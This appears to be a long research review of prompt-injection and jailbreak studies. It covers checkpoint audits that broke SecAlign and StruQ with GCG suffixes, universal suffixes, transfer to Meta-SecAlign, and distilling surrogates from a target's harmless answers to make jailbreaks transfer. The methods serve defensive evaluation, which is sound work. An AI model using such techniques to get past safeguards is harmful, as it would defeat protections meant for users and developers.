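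SecAlign uses preference optimisation. For each input x, it pairs a response y₊ that answers the user with a response y₋ that obeys the injected instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give the loss that the training minimises:

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good response and cuts the probability of the bad one to a quarter of its initial value, the expression inside σ becomes log 8 and the loss falls to about 0.12.

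SecAlign's training examples contain only simple injections, mostly instructions borrowed from other examples, but the defence still seemed to hold against automatically optimised suffixes. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on such defences, reports that SecAlign reduced the success rate of GCG, which optimises these suffixes, to about zero.

### The case for an unrealistically strong auditor

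A success rate near zero could mean that no suffix breaks the defence, or that many do and the search failed to find them. Running the same search again cannot show which is true, and a defence that survives only because current searches are poor may fail as soon as someone writes a better search.

Yang and colleagues propose testing a defence against an auditor who knows more than a real attacker would, because the auditor has both the final model's weights and the checkpoints from its training. If even this auditor fails, the developer has better evidence that the defence is strong. If the auditor succeeds, the developer learns about the weakness before release and doesn't have to guess which new attack will expose it.

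Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even then, and Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also cites Kerckhoffs, and argues that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, because the aim is to measure the strength of the defence and not the limits of one attacker.

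An audit with training checkpoints can show that a suffix breaks a defended model, but not whether anyone could find that suffix from the final model alone. Such a suffix is a warning, though the practical risk depends on how hard it is to find without checkpoints. Most ciphers similarly have a key that would unlock the message, and they are secure because finding it would take far too long. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, but they say a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day doesn't have that kind of security.

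### Why checkpoints make the search easier

Yang and colleagues explain the advantage with an approximation for a single training update:

f(s; θ′) ≈ f(s; θ) − η ∇f · ∇ℓ

The weights are θ before the update and θ′ after it. f is the log probability that the model obeys the injected instruction when the suffix *s* is present, ℓ is the loss that the defence's training minimises, and η sets the size of the update. The product ∇f · ∇ℓ is positive if weight changes that make the model more obedient to injections also raise the training loss. Since the training penalises that obedience, the product should usually be positive, and each update then makes the suffix slightly less effective.

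For example, suppose a suffix works with 90% probability and each update lowers f by 0.1. If nobody revises the suffix, the probability falls to about 81% after one update and about 0.6% after 50, so it helps to revise the suffix while the losses are still small.

Yang and colleagues call this argument a heuristic, and as with functional homotopy, only experiments can show whether the method works. In the attack they chart in detail, the probability of success often dropped at a new checkpoint, and a short search usually restored it. When they restarted the search from scratch at each checkpoint instead, it made progress on the early ones, but a few checkpoints later the probability stayed close to zero.

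The researchers also gave the final model the suffixes from successive checkpoints and examined how it divided its attention between the user's request and the injected text. Attention here measures how much one part of the input influences the model's processing of another. Later suffixes drew more attention to the injection, and most of the shift came from a short stretch early in training. The suffixes had therefore become more effective against the final model before the search reached it. These measurements cover only successful attacks.

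### Results on six defended models

Yang and colleagues trained three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, each with StruQ and with SecAlign. They used the public code for the two defences and saved their own checkpoints. They attacked each defended model on 50 samples from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of ordinary instructions.

In every sample, the injected instruction told the model to output a harmless phrase. An attack counted as successful only if the response began with the right word, so scoring did not depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful. However, producing one word is far less serious than what a real attacker would want, such as making an assistant send private emails to a stranger.

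The table gives the success rates in per cent. The standard test runs GCG on the final model for the usual number of steps. In the next column, GCG runs for as many steps on each sample as the checkpoint search used in total.

| Defence | Model | Standard test | Standard test, equal steps | Search through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 26 | 50 | 100 |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88 | 90 | 100 |
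| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48 | 52 | 90 |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32 | 32 | 84 |

The highest attack success rates were 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. On Llama 3, the rate against SecAlign rose from 6% to 88%, or from 3 of 50 samples to 44. The 95% confidence intervals for these two rates are about 1% to 17% and 76% to 96%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The 96% rate against SecAlign comes from a different model, so comparing it with the 6% would be misleading.

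The column with equal steps addresses the main criticism of the functional homotopy experiment, that it left some of the chain's work uncounted. The extra steps raised GCG's success rate on SecAlign by at most six points. Other ways of improving the standard search also did far worse than using the checkpoints on the Llama model. Starting from random strings left the rate at 6%, starting from a suffix that had worked on another sample raised it to 16%, and three published refinements of GCG reached between 2% and 16%. The checkpoints also helped a search method that uses no gradients, which succeeded on 80% of 20 samples with them and on none without them.

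The figures for the standard test are less settled. SecAlign's developers originally reported 0% for Llama 3, compared with 6% in this replication. Yang and colleagues found that the original code used different prompt formats to search for a suffix and to test it, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. Yang and colleagues' own paper gives two figures for StruQ on Llama 3, 26% and 42%. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SecAlign, have since reported a GCG success rate of 28.8% for SecAlign on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. None of these differences is nearly large enough to explain the 88% figure, but they show how much the results of a standard test can depend on implementation details.

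The audit also exposes weakness better than it ranks defences. Under the standard test, SecAlign did much better than StruQ on all three models. With the checkpoints, the gap shrank to 4–12 points, and every defended model was within 16 points of its undefended version, on which GCG succeeded at least 98% of the time. A developer choosing between two defences would learn more by also comparing how much searching each attack needed.

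When Yang and colleagues tried the method on jailbreaks, it helped much less. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on extra examples of refusal and attacked it with shorter suffixes. The method raised the success rate from 56% to 68% on a test that looks for stock refusal phrases. It also raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.50 when a model rated the answers from 0 to 1. The experiment used only 50 requests per method, so chance alone would produce a 12-point gap about one time in five. The evidence for checkpoint audits is therefore much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

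### One suffix, many attempts

Yang and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, which work on many prompts, because finding a new suffix for every prompt would be slow and an attacker who hides text in a web page may not know what the user will ask. They developed each suffix on ten samples and tried it on 198 others from the same collection. Against Llama 3 defended with SecAlign, the suffix from the checkpoint search succeeded on 75.3% of the new samples. The standard search found no suffix that worked on any of them, even when given the same number of steps.

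An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability ASR, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − ASR)ᵏ

With a single-attempt rate of 75.3% and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.247⁵, or about 99.9%.

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the next. They are not independent if the attacker sends the same suffix and prompt each time to a model that always picks its most likely next token, because the result will always be the same. Even with five different prompts, the outcomes may be correlated. Suppose the suffix works on every prompt in three-quarters of applications and on none in the rest. Its average success rate is then 75%, but an attacker who makes five attempts against one application also has only a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

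The formula is also accurate only if the single-attempt rate stays the same wherever the attacker uses the suffix. On 500 samples from a different collection, the rate for the same defended Llama model fell to 40%, which would give about a 92% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. The rates for the Mistral and Qwen2 versions of SecAlign showed almost no drop, at 89% and 79% on the new collection.

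For another attack, the formula greatly overestimates the success rate over ten attempts. *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated attacks on prompt injection defences, reports results for a method that Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). The target was the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, an improved form of SecAlign. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one attempt and 70% with ten. For ten independent attempts at 48%, the formula gives 99.9%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over easy and hard cases. On some of the harder benchmarks, ten attempts raised success from 1% to only 4%, while the formula predicts about 10%.

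### Transfer to a separately released model

Yang and colleagues trained all the models in the main experiment themselves. They also tried their suffixes on a released Meta-SecAlign model to see whether the suffixes could affect a model that someone else had trained. Chen and colleagues created Meta-SecAlign because the original defence damaged larger models' ability to use software tools. They changed where the simulated injections appear in the training examples and had the model write its own training responses, then released the defended weights.

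Suffixes from the checkpoint search on SecAlign-defended Llama 3 succeeded on Meta-SecAlign 63.9% of the time, while those from the standard search never did. The standard search had rarely found a suffix that worked even on the defended Llama 3, so it had little to transfer, and the result doesn't show that checkpoint suffixes are inherently better at transferring. More importantly, an attack the researchers developed on their own copy of a defence worked on a model whose checkpoints they had never had.

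However, the surrogate and target both came from Meta's Llama 3 series and had gone through similar defensive training. When Yang and colleagues used the defended Mistral and Qwen2 models as surrogates, the success rate on Meta-SecAlign was 0%. A shared defence was evidently not enough for attacks to transfer between model families.

### The objection that attackers don't have checkpoints

Developers seldom publish the checkpoints from their defensive training, and an outsider who attacks a commercial service usually doesn't even have the final weights. A success rate of 88% with access to the checkpoints could therefore greatly overstate the danger.

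Yang and colleagues reply that the audit is meant to show whether working suffixes exist, and that an attacker could also find one through a better search, a leak or luck. A universal suffix would need to be found only once. They also report that an attack without checkpoints succeeded on 90% of 20 samples. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%, but even the lower end is far above the success rates that had made these defences look safe.

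Later attacks by other teams provide better evidence, and none of them needed checkpoints from the defences' training. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to break StruQ in every case they tested. They also attacked Meta-SecAlign on a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. A fixed set of known injections had succeeded 2% of the time on that benchmark, while their search, which adapted to the defence, succeeded 96% of the time. Wen and colleagues reported a 98% success rate against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign with only black-box access, compared with 21% for GCG. *PISmith* averaged 87% against the same model with a single attempt.

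The attacks are independent of the Imperial College team, but some of the defences' developers took part in them. One member of Nasr's team also worked on StruQ, and several members of Wen's team also worked on SecAlign. If anything, this overlap makes the results more credible, since researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own work. Chen and colleagues now cite such attacks and acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection "is not solved".

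These results confirm the audit's warning that the low success rates reflected weak attacks. They are weaker evidence that the audit can predict which defences will fail. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and defeated all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. Because every defence failed, an audit that always predicted failure would have been right every time. A more demanding test would check whether a defence that survives the checkpoint audit also survives later attacks.

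Surviving the audit would not prove a defence secure either. The auditor has unusually good information but searches only for short strings to add to a prompt, and people can devise injections that no such search would consider. In a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues point out that an evaluation can show at most that strong attempts to break a defence failed.

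### What developers could do with the results

Yang and colleagues propose that developers run a checkpoint audit before releasing a defended model. Saving the checkpoints takes storage but no extra training, and the audit uses an existing search method. On SecAlign-defended Llama 3, almost half of the successful attacks took fewer than 1,000 steps, or less than 50 minutes at the team's speed of about three seconds a step. Some took several thousand steps.

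Keeping too few checkpoints can make a defence look stronger than it is. In one comparison, the search succeeded on all 20 samples when it used every training checkpoint, but on only 20% of them when it used five. The result also supports the explanation of why the method works, since each new search has more to repair when the gaps between checkpoints are larger.

Developers could also use the successful suffixes as training data. Yang and colleagues briefly trained the defended Llama model further on 30 of the audited samples, suffixes included, and then audited it again on the other 20. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from the standard search reduced it only to 85%, and training on the injected instruction without any suffix reduced it to 95%. The model had therefore learned more than just to ignore that instruction. But the same instruction appeared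 in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would extend to other instructions. With only 20 test samples, the true success rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Since half of the attacks still worked, Yang and colleagues recommend adding other protections, such as detectors that look for injections and limits on what an AI agent may do with its tools. But Nasr and colleagues bypassed three of the four detectors they tested more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Limits on tools can contain the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an assistant that needs the user's approval to send email cannot forward private messages on its own, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so.

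## A surrogate trained to resemble its target

In the checkpoint study, suffixes developed on a defended Llama model often worked on a separately released Llama model, while those developed on Mistral and Qwen2 never did. One possible reason is that attacks transfer between models that process text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this idea in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026, first posted in June 2025 under a different title) by comparing 20 models and then training surrogates to be more like their targets. A model's representation of a prompt is the set of activations the prompt produces.

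### Strength and success

In this study, a judge scores ten responses to each jailbreak from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The jailbreak's strength is the mean of those scores, and its success is the highest. A prompt that scores 0 nine times and 1 once has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1, while a prompt that scores 0.6 every time has 0.6 on both measures. Strength measures how reliably a prompt overcomes a model's refusals, while success measures the worst response in ten attempts, which matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. Angell and colleagues used strength for the surrogate and success for the target.

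The two measures often differ widely. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter they differed by at least 0.75. A study that collects only one response per prompt could easily misclassify many of these prompts.

Even ten responses are far too few to detect rare failures, as Angell (2026) said in a talk about the study. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, ten responses will include one only about 1% of the time. With millions of users, though, the same model would give many such answers.

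Angell and other researchers have since used partly weakened models to estimate these rare failures. They collect responses from a copy that complies more often, then correct for the difference between the copy and the original:

P(harmful) ≈ average over responses r from the copy of [ h(r) × p(r) / q(r) ]

Here h(r) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not, p(r) is the probability that the original would give that response, and q(r) is the probability that the copy would. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the copy 10% of the time, and the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. Among 1,000 responses from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as one-thousandth of a response, so the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%. With 1,000 responses from the original, there would be about a 90% chance that none was harmful.

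In a test on 313 plain harmful requests, this method used 5% as many responses as direct counting, which took 10,000 per request. The researchers removed only part of the refusal direction's effect. A copy weakened too much would mostly have produced harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimate could have been badly wrong.

### Measuring similarity

The activations of two models are hard to compare directly because they may differ in number and arrangement. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model represents as close together. They took this measure from research on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models with different training data and objectives are converging on similar representations of the world.

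For each prompt, the measure finds the *k* other prompts whose activations are closest, and draws a link to each of them. Doing this for every prompt gives a set of links for each model. The similarity of two models is then

number of links that both models have / number of distinct links across the two models

Take five prompts, A to E, and let *k* be 2.

| Prompt | Nearest two in the first model | Nearest two in the second model | Shared links |
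|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | 1 |
| B | A, C | A, D | 1 |
| C | B, D | D, E | 1 |
| D | C, E | B, C | 1 |
| E | C, D | C, D | 2 |

Each model has ten links, and the two models share six. There are 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 distinct links, so the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Stretching or rotating all of a model's activations would not change its links or the similarity.

The real comparison used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. If the neighbours were random, two models would share about one of the 100, which gives a similarity of 0.005. A similarity of 0.5 means they share 67 on average.

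Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts, which kept the measure largely separate from the models' refusals. If similarity still predicted which jailbreaks transfer, the cause could be something more general than safety training. They took the activations from four-fifths of the way through each network because similarity at that depth best predicted transfer. Choosing the depth this way may have made the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

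### The comparison of 20 models

The 20 open-weight models, all from 2024, belong to the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have between 500 million and 70 billion weights. Angell and colleagues applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. Each model gave ten responses per prompt, so the judge scored about two million responses.

For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted whether it would succeed on the target. A prompt counted as successful if at least one response scored 0.5 or more. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the surrogate than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. For example, suppose two prompts that succeeded on the target had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the surrogate, and two that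 failed had strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. The successful prompt had the higher strength in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Highly similar models never showed weak transfer by this measure. Transfer between less similar models varied and was sometimes strong. Similarity was therefore more useful for identifying good surrogates than for ruling out bad ones. Angell described the overall correlation as loose.

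The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the models are that large, and three of those are 70B versions of Llama. The six form 15 pairs, and each model appears in five of them, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

AUROC is also narrower than the everyday meaning of transfer, since it measures whether the same prompts tend to work better on both models, not how many prompts work on both. Some of that agreement may have little to do with safety, because two models could both fail on many prompts that neither could decipher. Several of the 33 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher or remove letters from it, and a model that cannot work out what the prompt means will give a useless answer, which the judge scores near 0.

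The most similar models usually belong to the same family. Models from one developer may share pretraining data and examples of what to refuse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of similar safety training.

At Angell's talk, an audience member suggested comparing a Llama model before and after it learned to refuse. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that such counterexamples were possible and said that similarity might be only a proxy for the real cause. All 20 models in the study had received safety training, so it included no pair like this.

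In the functional homotopy experiments, suffixes that worked on the original Llama models often failed on weakened copies, even though fine-tuning had changed the copies relatively little. Nobody measured how similar the copies were to the originals, but if they were very similar, they would be an exception to the pattern Angell and colleagues found.

### Training on the target's harmless answers

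To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make surrogates more similar to their targets by distillation. They trained each surrogate on its target's answers to harmless instructions. They used three pairs of models, each from two different families: Qwen 2.5 7B trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B.

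The training data also included refusals of harmful requests, about one for every ten harmless examples. The surrogate had written these refusals before the training began. According to Angell, the surrogate's safety training broke down when the researchers left them out.

Distillation raised the similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B from 0.28 to 0.42. The average number of neighbours they shared, out of the nearest 100, rose from about 44 to 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because they already had so much in common.

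The researchers then selected the prompts that were strong against the surrogate and calculated their average success on the target. This average rose in all three pairs as distillation continued, both for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and for suffixes developed with GCG on each surrogate. The researchers also used a copy without refusals to prepare the GCG attacks. Angell described the gain for these attacks as marginal in the pair with the smallest models, almost 50% in relative terms in the next pair, and even larger in the third.

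The gains seem to grow with model size, but three pairs can't establish that. The surrogate and target both got larger, and the model families also changed. Angell suspected that the surrogate's size mattered more than the target's.

Unlike weakening, this approach can preserve the surrogate's refusals. A weakened model may comply with almost any harmful request it can understand, so a prompt's strength against it is poor evidence of whether the prompt can overcome another model's safety training. With a surrogate that still refuses, researchers can distinguish prompts that overcome refusals from those that do not. Distillation may also make the surrogate behave more like the target, which would make that distinction more useful.

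Distillation requires only the target's answers to ordinary questions, so an attacker could use it against a commercial model without access to its weights. The company could not detect this by looking for harmful requests. However, the attacker could not use the similarity measure to check whether the distillation had worked, because the measure requires the target's activations.

### Other explanations of the distillation result

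The set of prompts and the target stayed the same during distillation. Apart from random variation, the average success against the target could therefore rise only because different prompts from the set were strong against the surrogate.

If 100 prompts are strong against a surrogate and 40 of them work on the target, the transfer rate is 40%. If distillation then teaches the surrogate to resist 30 of the other 60, the rate rises to 40/70, or 57%, although no additional prompt works on the target. Distillation could also raise the rate by making the surrogate vulnerable to more of the prompts that work on the target. Angell and colleagues describe the surrogate as inheriting the target's vulnerabilities, but either change could raise the average transfer rate.

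There is evidence that surrogates sometimes became more resistant. One role-play prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen 2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B largely resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, the prompt became much less effective against it. Angell called the example interesting but said it could not support any sweeping conclusion, and noted that this jailbreak had the biggest gap between models.

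The GCG results are better evidence because the researchers developed new suffixes after distillation, so the suffixes could have become better at exploiting weaknesses that the two models shared. But the average again included only suffixes that were strong against the surrogate, and the researchers tried only one type of optimised attack. Comparing the total number of suffixes that worked on the target before and after distillation would help to show how useful the method would be to an attacker.

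Training on another model's answers can also change a surrogate in ways the similarity measure doesn't capture. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues) discusses "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up undesirable traits from its teacher through harmless training data. If the surrogates acquired some of their targets' habits this way, those habits could have increased transfer, and the rise in similarity could have been a side effect.

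Distillation might also have weakened the surrogates' safety, despite the added refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open-weight models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the training made them less safe. But general weakening doesn't explain the fixed-set result well, because it would probably have made many more prompts strong against the surrogate, including ones that fail on the target, and so lowered the transfer rate.

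An audience member asked Angell whether the surrogate had learned resistance from its teacher or whether any further training would have had the same effect. Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Training the same surrogate on harmless answers from a model other than the target would help to answer this. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, resemblance to that target would not be the cause. The experiments within model families could also have helped, because training barely changed similarity there, but the paper doesn't report whether transfer changed.

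### Do jailbreaks exploit shared representations?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations that models share, and that failures of safety training to generalise are not the whole explanation. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. In the abstract of the published version, they wrote instead that increasing similarity "systematically increases" it, which fits the evidence better.

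The published version adds that role-play and other persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues suggest that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. This is plausible, but ciphers would also transfer poorly if only some of the models could decode them.

Some other studies support parts of the hypothesis. In *One Leak Away* (2025), classifiers used a pretrained model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version of that model. Their accuracy was about 75% or higher for versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, including one they had not been trained on. This shows that a pretrained model's activations contain information about transfer to its fine-tuned versions, but it doesn't show that unrelated models share the same weaknesses.

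In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in the activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. This suggests that several kinds of jailbreak rely on a common mechanism. Angell, however, suspects there are several mechanisms, because optimised suffixes seem to suppress the refusal direction, while role-play prompts may instead create a conflict between the model's aims of being helpful and avoiding harm.

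*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a partly competing explanation. It proves, in a simple case, that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing those inputs differently. Jailbreaks created by directly altering a language model's activations worked on that model but failed to transfer to others. Similar attacks could transfer between models that process both images and text if the models' representations were closely enough aligned.

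On this account, attacks transfer readily when they work through an input both models receive in the same form, such as the text of a prompt. Similarity between the models' representations matters mainly for attacks on the representations themselves. That could explain why Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some dissimilar models. Two models may interpret a role-play prompt in much the same way even if their activations differ.

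The evidence is also consistent with gaps in safety training. If two models represent prompts similarly and learn to refuse similar examples, they may fail to generalise to the same unusual prompts. The gaps would then exist because safety training was limited, and they would coincide because the models share representations. In the 2026 talk, Angell described jailbreaks as exploiting a lack of generalisation, and proposed training models to respond consistently with and without an attack. This view is closer to the gap explanation than the paper's conclusion suggests.

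Angell and colleagues recommend adding safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Developers can inspect and update these without retraining the model. This is sensible advice even if the hypothesis is wrong, since models' own refusals often fail. But the classifiers are usually neural networks too, and the hypothesis implies that they might share some of the chat model's weaknesses if they represent text in much the same way. The experiments did not include any classifiers. Outside safeguards also do little for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

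## When jailbreaks do and do not transfer

Experiments have found that automatically generated jailbreak suffixes transfer much less than researchers first believed, with large differences between targets. The early belief goes back to Zou and colleagues, who called their suffixes "highly transferable" after trying them on commercial models. If suffixes generally transferred that well, a small open-weight model would be enough to attack almost any other, and the choice of surrogate would hardly matter. Angell and colleagues tried to explain why some jailbreaks transfer.

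### A test on 13 models

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested suffixes on 13 open-weight models. Six, two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, had gone through safety training based on people's or models' preferences between responses. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had not. The researchers ran GCG for up to 24 hours per suffix on 25 harmful requests. They measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the share of harmful responses, because some models already complied with many requests that had no suffix.

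The first suffixes were developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, as in Zou and colleagues' work. They worked to some extent on a few of the other models without preference training, such as Koala and MPT-7B-Chat. On the six models with preference training, their average effect was close to zero. Two other search methods gave the same pattern.

The results are consistent with the 2023 study. When Meade and colleagues followed the original method on four models that both teams had tested, they got similar success rates. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two studies' findings differed mainly because Meade and colleagues tested a wider range of target models. The suffixes failed completely on Llama 2 7B Chat, for which the original study gave no transfer rate.

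Resistant models did not make better surrogates. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama 2 7B Chat and the 13B version in either direction. However, many of them barely worked even on the model they were developed on. The three developed on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of them produced no harmful responses, and the third produced them for about three of the 25 requests. The failed transfers are therefore weak evidence about whether the two Llama models share weaknesses.

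The search may also have missed suffixes that work, because Meade and colleagues looked for a single suffix for all 25 requests. That is harder than finding a separate suffix for each request, which the attack using a chain of weakened models did for almost every request against Llama 2 7B.

### Refusing without resisting

Meade and colleagues also found that a model can learn to refuse without learning to resist attacks. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on the chat version's responses. The resulting model gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests than one of the Starling models. Yet 100 steps of suffix search raised its rate of harmful responses by at least 40 points, but did not raise the rates of Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling. Two models fine-tuned on other collections of safe responses were similarly easy to attack. Suffixes that worked on such models also tended to work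 on requests about quite different subjects.

A surrogate made by distillation can learn to answer and even refuse like its target, yet still be much easier to attack.

It is less clear that preference training made the other models resistant. In the one comparison that changed only the training method, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights on the same data, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one by preference optimisation. The two versions were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work well. Several of the resistant models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them. Differences in data, scale or testing could therefore explain some or all of the resistance.

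The judge's scoring is unlikely to account for the failures to transfer. It checked responses for harmful content but not for relevance to the request, so it may have counted some useless answers as successes.

### What predicts whether a suffix works

Even on a single model, some suffixes work on many requests and others on almost none. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the model's activations. They used GCG to develop 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study concerns transfer between requests, with a smaller experiment on transfer between models.

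The researchers took three measurements, all based on the refusal direction. The first is the refusal score of the plain request. The second is the push, or how far the suffix lowers that score. The third is the sideways shift, or how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. In the made-up model with two activations, the harmful request had a refusal score of 7 and a topic score of 1. The jailbreak changed these scores to 2.2 and 4.6, so the push is 7 − 2.2 = 4.8 and the sideways shift is 4.6 − 1 = 3.6.

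The table shows how the odds of success change when one measurement rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their average. The last row gives the share of the variation in success that the measurements account for.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Sideways shift | × 1.3 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.7 |
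| Refusal score of the plain request | × 0.3 | × 0.01 | × 0.3 | no clear effect |
| Variation accounted for | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

If a suffix has a 5% chance of working on a request, multiplying the odds by 21 raises the chance to about 53%, while multiplying them by 2.9 raises it only to 13%. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the refusal score of the plain request mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a poor predictor, accounting for less than 5% of the variation on any model.

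These are correlations, and the strongest is not very surprising. Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting, and a model that is about to comply will usually have a low refusal score, whatever the reason. The push may therefore be partly a sign that the attack has worked rather than an independent cause.

Their interventions are a better test of cause, but the effects were small. In the first, they reworded requests to see whether a lower refusal score made suffixes more successful. It did, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so changes in the score accounted for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. In the second, they changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, and the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. In a smaller experiment, favouring a larger sideways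 shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The 2.1% and 2.7% figures are each the best of six versions of the search, so they probably overstate the improvement. The versions that favoured these shifts most heavily did worse than the ordinary search.

The interventions were all tests of transfer between requests on one model. The evidence on transfer between models is only correlational and comes from a single pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. This could be because a more resistant surrogate produces better attacks, since Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two. It could also be because Qwen is an easier target, since it was much easier to attack with its own suffixes too. For suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen, the push again predicted success. In the other direction, too few attacks worked to show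 any clear relationship.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

The proof in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* explains why an attack that directly alters one model's activations usually fails on another, even if the two models behave identically.

Suppose one network turns an input into the numbers 3 and 8 and outputs the first number. Another stores the same numbers in the opposite order, 8 and 3, and outputs the second. Both output 3, and any change to the input affects the two outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 2 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises to 5 while the second's stays at 3. To change the second network's output in the same way, the attacker would need to know where that network stores the number it outputs.

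The general version writes a network's output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations for input x and w is a list of weights. The second network computes the same function, but its activations are a rotated version of the first network's. If an attacker finds the change to the activations that most affects the first network, and makes the same change in the second, the effect there is only a fraction of the original:

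R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

Q is the rotation and θ is the angle between w and Qw. If the rotation is random, R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the change is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. With H activations, the average size of R is about √(2/(πH)), which is 1.2% for 4,096 activations.

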